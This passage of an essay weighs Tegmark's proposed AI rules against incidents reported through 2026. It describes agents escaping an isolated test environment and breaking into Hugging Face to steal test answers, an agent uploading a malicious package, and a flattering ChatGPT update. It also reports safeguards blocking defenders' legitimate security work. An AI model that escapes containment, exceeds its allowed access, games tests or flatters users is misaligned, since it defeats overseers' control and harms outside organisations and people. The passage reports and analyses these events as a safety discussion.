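Christiano was probably right about WebGPT itself, but a company that waives a rule for a weak model may find it hard to restore the rule for a strong one, because by then its customers depend on what the rule forbids. Hilton had considered the worry about bad precedents and was not persuaded. But the argument for WebGPT was that it had little ability and no direct way to act on the world. Fifteen months later, OpenAI had much stronger models and was testing plugins that could send emails.

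OpenAI could still withdraw access, as it had promised when it launched the API. In March 2023, it gave Codex's users three days' notice that it was shutting the model down, since newer models could do the same work. Researchers whose experiments relied on Codex protested, and OpenAI kept it available to them. Restoring the rule against internet access would have been much harder. By October 2023, both ChatGPT and Bard could read the web, and an article in Fortune (2023) discussed whether they were a better way to search and how much their answers needed checking. A company that cut off its chatbot's web access would have had a worse product than its rival.

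## Have the dangers he named appeared, and would the rules have helped?

By December 2026, much of what Tegmark feared in April 2023 had happened on a small scale, but none of it had led to a catastrophe. AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and speeding up their research. Agents had broken into other organisations' computers, and spies had built an attack around a commercial model. It is harder to say whether his rules would have prevented any of this. In the best-known incident, the agent reached the internet even though OpenAI had tried to keep it offline.

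### Coding and self-improvement

In 2021, OpenAI's Codex failed most short programming exercises on the first attempt. By early 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing 70 to 90 per cent of the code the company used to develop future models, according to a TIME report quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI said one of its new coding models had helped build itself. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

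These figures can mislead, because writing code is only part of AI research. Someone also has to decide which experiments to run and notice when a result is wrong. Transformer noted that when OpenAI tested its best model on problems that had delayed its own researchers and engineers, the model solved 8 per cent of them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon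 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The individual numbers are rough. Early in 2026, METR put one model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because it had few tasks that long, as Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

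The writer Ramez Naam thinks the time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in a real job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which had published less.

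Anthropic did let METR examine its internal records. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment. The speedup did not surprise the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, but he noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's own team had not expected it to be so large.

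The coding rule was meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, which is more than a doubling of speed with people still in charge. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the explosion as a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, and the added research effort produces better AI. If the boost grows with each round, progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. If researchers run short of chips for their experiments, extra labour achieves less and the loop weakens. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. The first doubling had not run into a shortage of chips, though a later one might.

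So far, each round of AI improvement has taken months or years. The writer Tomas Pueyo, who once feared that an AI would make itself superhuman within hours, counted the slower pace as a reason to worry less in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026). The slower pace doesn't refute Tegmark, who expected very fast doublings only once humans had dropped out of the process. He told Democracy Now! in July 2026 that AGI had not arrived. By a measure he helped devise, GPT-4 was 27 per cent of the way there and GPT-5 was 57 per cent. He also said that companies were trying to have AI improve itself because it had become so good at writing programs. The link between coding and self-improvement was mostly theoretical when he proposed the coding rule, but it is now a large part of how the companies work.

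### Agents on the internet

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some unreleased models could exploit software weaknesses. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) report in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and placed them in what it called a "highly isolated" environment. The models still got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers. According to Pueyo, this took four days and more than 17,000 actions, and neither company noticed for days.

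Hugging Face had already gone to the police when OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible for the breach. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) called the breach serious and its immediate consequences limited, but pointed out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Tegmark gave much the same assessment on Democracy Now!, saying that the agent had entered four outside organisations without doing enormous harm and calling it "a canary in the coal mine". He also said passive chatbots were now "so yesterday", whereas in 2023 he had taken some comfort from GPT-4 being an oracle that only answered questions.

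How much the incident shows about ordinary AI products is open to dispute. In *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) questioned whether the model had gone rogue, explaining that OpenAI had given its models a collection of 869 hacking scenarios and so had asked them to hack. It had not, however, asked them to hack another company. Pueyo noted that the models had committed crimes in pursuit of a very narrow goal, but added that if their instructions amounted to getting the answers by any means, they had shown some restraint in only stealing them.

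There were other cases. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer that involved its agents, according to Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software. Programmers install code from such libraries, so a package like this could reach people who have nothing to do with Anthropic.

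A model that is truly offline cannot upload a package or break into another company. But OpenAI had tried to follow the no-internet rule, at least for its July test. In September, another of its agents reached the internet from a closed training environment, and the company took 2.5 hours to stop it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

### Persuasion

Tegmark's first worry was that people would use AI to manipulate others. Chatbots can change people's political opinions, but keeping psychology books from a model might not make it much less persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) compared strategies that models were told to use in experiments with nearly 77,000 people. Supplying lots of facts and evidence worked better than using techniques borrowed from psychology, and a model could do it without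 having read any psychology books. However, the more persuasive models also made more false statements.

The experiments did not test Tegmark's other fear, that an AI might persuade the people overseeing it to release it. The agent that left OpenAI's test environment did not need to persuade anyone to let it out.

Models can also learn to please people without reading about human psychology. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made it flatter users, and partly blamed its use of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Tegmark's example of recommendation algorithms is similar. A rule about what companies reward a model for would have dealt with both cases better than a rule about what it reads.

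### Misuse by outsiders

The API rule was meant to stop "nefarious actors" from building powerful models into their own programs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had done this with Claude. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. People chose the targets and made the main decisions, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group used Anthropic's programming tool rather than the API directly, but the danger was the one Tegmark had described.

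Anthropic closed the accounts once it found them, which supports OpenAI's old argument that an API is safer than publishing the weights. It also shows the argument's limit, since the group had already broken into some of its targets by then.

When defenders at Hugging Face turned to commercial models for help investigating the July attack, the models' safeguards against hacking blocked their work. They switched to a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers, and said they finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to Pueyo. If American companies had followed the API rule, neither the spies nor the defenders could have used their models, but both could still have used downloadable ones.

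### The limits of autumn 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing its review of the summer's incidents, Slashdot reported. Training resumed on 1 October, and the company later announced that its frontier models, the most capable ones, would no longer have live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models use a stored copy of the web instead (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*).

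OpenAI now isolates its strongest models while it trains them, which restores part of the internet rule it had set aside for WebGPT in 2021. Christiano had warned developers not to rely on isolating a dangerous model, and OpenAI does not rely on isolation alone. It had its best models attack the barrier, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how they found new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

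The new limit satisfies Tegmark's podcast version of the rule during training, because a model can't browse the live web or contact strangers. It doesn't satisfy the version in TIME, because a model can learn about manipulation just as well from a stored copy of the web. The Omega Team in *Life 3.0* made much the same arrangement for Prometheus. The limit also still lets ChatGPT's customers use its browser. The rule was probably easier to restore for models in training because OpenAI could do so without making its product worse.

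Anthropic's limits are closer to the API and arms-race rules. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. Its existing models remain on sale, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so outside developers can keep building with them. Tegmark's rule had no exception for models already on the market.

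The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to other projects, including alignment, the effort to make AI act as its developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he considered six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tegmark had written that no player could pause alone, but Anthropic showed that a company could at least delay training alone, shortly after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Six weeks is much shorter than the pause of six months or more that the 2023 letter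 asked for, and Amodei wants legislation to slow the whole industry.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait addresses the coding rule's purpose, but Anthropic has no plan to stop teaching Claude to code. Two weeks is short, and the wait does not apply to models already in use.

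### Would following the rules have made people safer?

If every company had followed all of Tegmark's rules from 2023 on, the incidents of 2026 would probably not have happened. A model that couldn't program could not have broken into Hugging Face, and spies could not have built an attack around a model that nobody would sell them. But the abilities that made the attacks possible also let people use AI to write software, check an answer against its sources, and find security flaws before an attacker does, and the rules would have prevented most of those uses too.

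Keeping models offline while still teaching them to code would have meant giving up less, but the July incident shows why it might not have been enough. OpenAI had trained its models to be good at getting past computer security, then relied on computer security to contain them. Yudkowsky had long predicted that containment would fail, though the failure he described best was a human gatekeeper letting the AI out. The barrier still had some value. On Pueyo's timeline, about two days passed between the agent's first attempt to get out and its entry into Hugging Face. Someone watching could have stopped it in that time, but apparently nobody was. Monitoring makes an imperfect barrier much more useful, and Tegmark's short list didn't include it.

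Whether the rules would have helped overall depends on how AI would have developed under them from the start, which nobody can observe. Much would have depended on who obeyed. If only the leading American companies had done so, others might have caught up using downloadable models, and the same incidents might have come later from less careful developers. If everyone had obeyed, AI would probably have advanced more slowly, because programming tools earn money for the companies and speed up their research. Safety researchers would then have had more time, but weaker models to study.

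Altman argued for early release because society would learn from small failures before it faced large ones. OpenAI's new limits fit that account fairly well, since the company tightened its containment after breaches that did limited damage. They also fit Tegmark's account, since OpenAI ended live internet access for models in training only after agents had entered other organisations' systems. The first serious breach hit an AI company and not a hospital, which was luck as much as planning.

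On Democracy Now!, Tegmark asked governments to treat AI companies like drug companies and restaurants, which must meet safety standards before they can sell anything. He no longer presents his case as a list of things AI should never learn or touch. Apart from a ban on recursive self-improvement, his proposal would let companies teach a model to code or browse if they first showed that the result was safe.
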